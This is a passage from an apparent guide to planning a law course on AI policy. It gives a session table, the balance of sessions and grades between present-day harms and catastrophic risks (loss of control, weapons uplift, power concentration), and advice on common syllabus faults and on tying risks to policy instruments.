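| 7 | Uplift studies, access rules and screening | None | Weapons uplift |
| 8 | Rules on open weights | Sexual deepfakes | Weapons uplift |
| 9 | Consumer protection | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | None |
| 10 | Liability and insurance | Injuries linked to chatbots | Loss of control, through Weil's drug trial |
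| 11 | Limits on presidential power | None | Power concentration in government |
| 12 | Antitrust and corporate law | Price fixing | Power concentration in companies |
| 13 | Debate on a current bill | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill |

If each half of a paired session counts as 0.5, present-day harms get 5.5 of the 13 sessions, or 42%. Catastrophic risks also get 5.5, with 2.5 for loss of control and 1.5 each for weapons uplift and power concentration. The other two sessions are the introduction and the debate. The split does not have to be equal, and the plan's obvious drawback is that it leaves out copyright, which takes up three of the 13 classes at George Mason. A teacher could move the material on halting a model into session 4 and use session 5 for copyright. Catastrophic risks would then have 4.5 sessions, including 1.5 for loss of control.

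Graded work should follow roughly the same balance. The hiring memo could count for 25% of the grade, the incident exercise for 15%, the student's choice of the weapons memo or the presidential power brief for 15%, and participation for 5%. A final exam worth 40% would have two equally weighted questions, one on present-day harms and one on catastrophic risks. Present-day harms would then account for 45% of the grade and catastrophic risks for 50%. Students who chose the weapons memo would do no graded work on power concentration, and those who chose the brief would do none on weapons, unless the exam covered the subject they had skipped.

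A common fault in syllabi is to leave "existential risk" to a single week at the end. At Stanford, for example, law students didn't have to attend the last lecture, and other students had already handed in their papers and policy memos. One session is also too short to explain three different dangers and the law on each. A teacher with only one session should choose one risk and teach it before midterm, when students can still write about it.

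Advocacy without a counter-argument is harder to spot, because a one-sided reading list can look thorough. Instructors can check whether a student could write a good essay for either side from the assigned readings alone. A list containing only warnings about rogue AI would fail this check, as would a bias session that included the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo but not those for the 13 later models.

Some sessions name a risk without connecting it to any policy instrument. Students hear that AI might help someone seize power, agree that this would be terrible, and have nothing to analyse. Open Casebook's template avoids this by requiring students to address their policy memo to a person with the authority to act, after discussing the choice with their professor. This requirement matters most for power concentration, because a student who writes to "the government" hasn't yet decided whether Congress,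 a court or a company's board should stop the president or the chief executive, or what law would let them do it.
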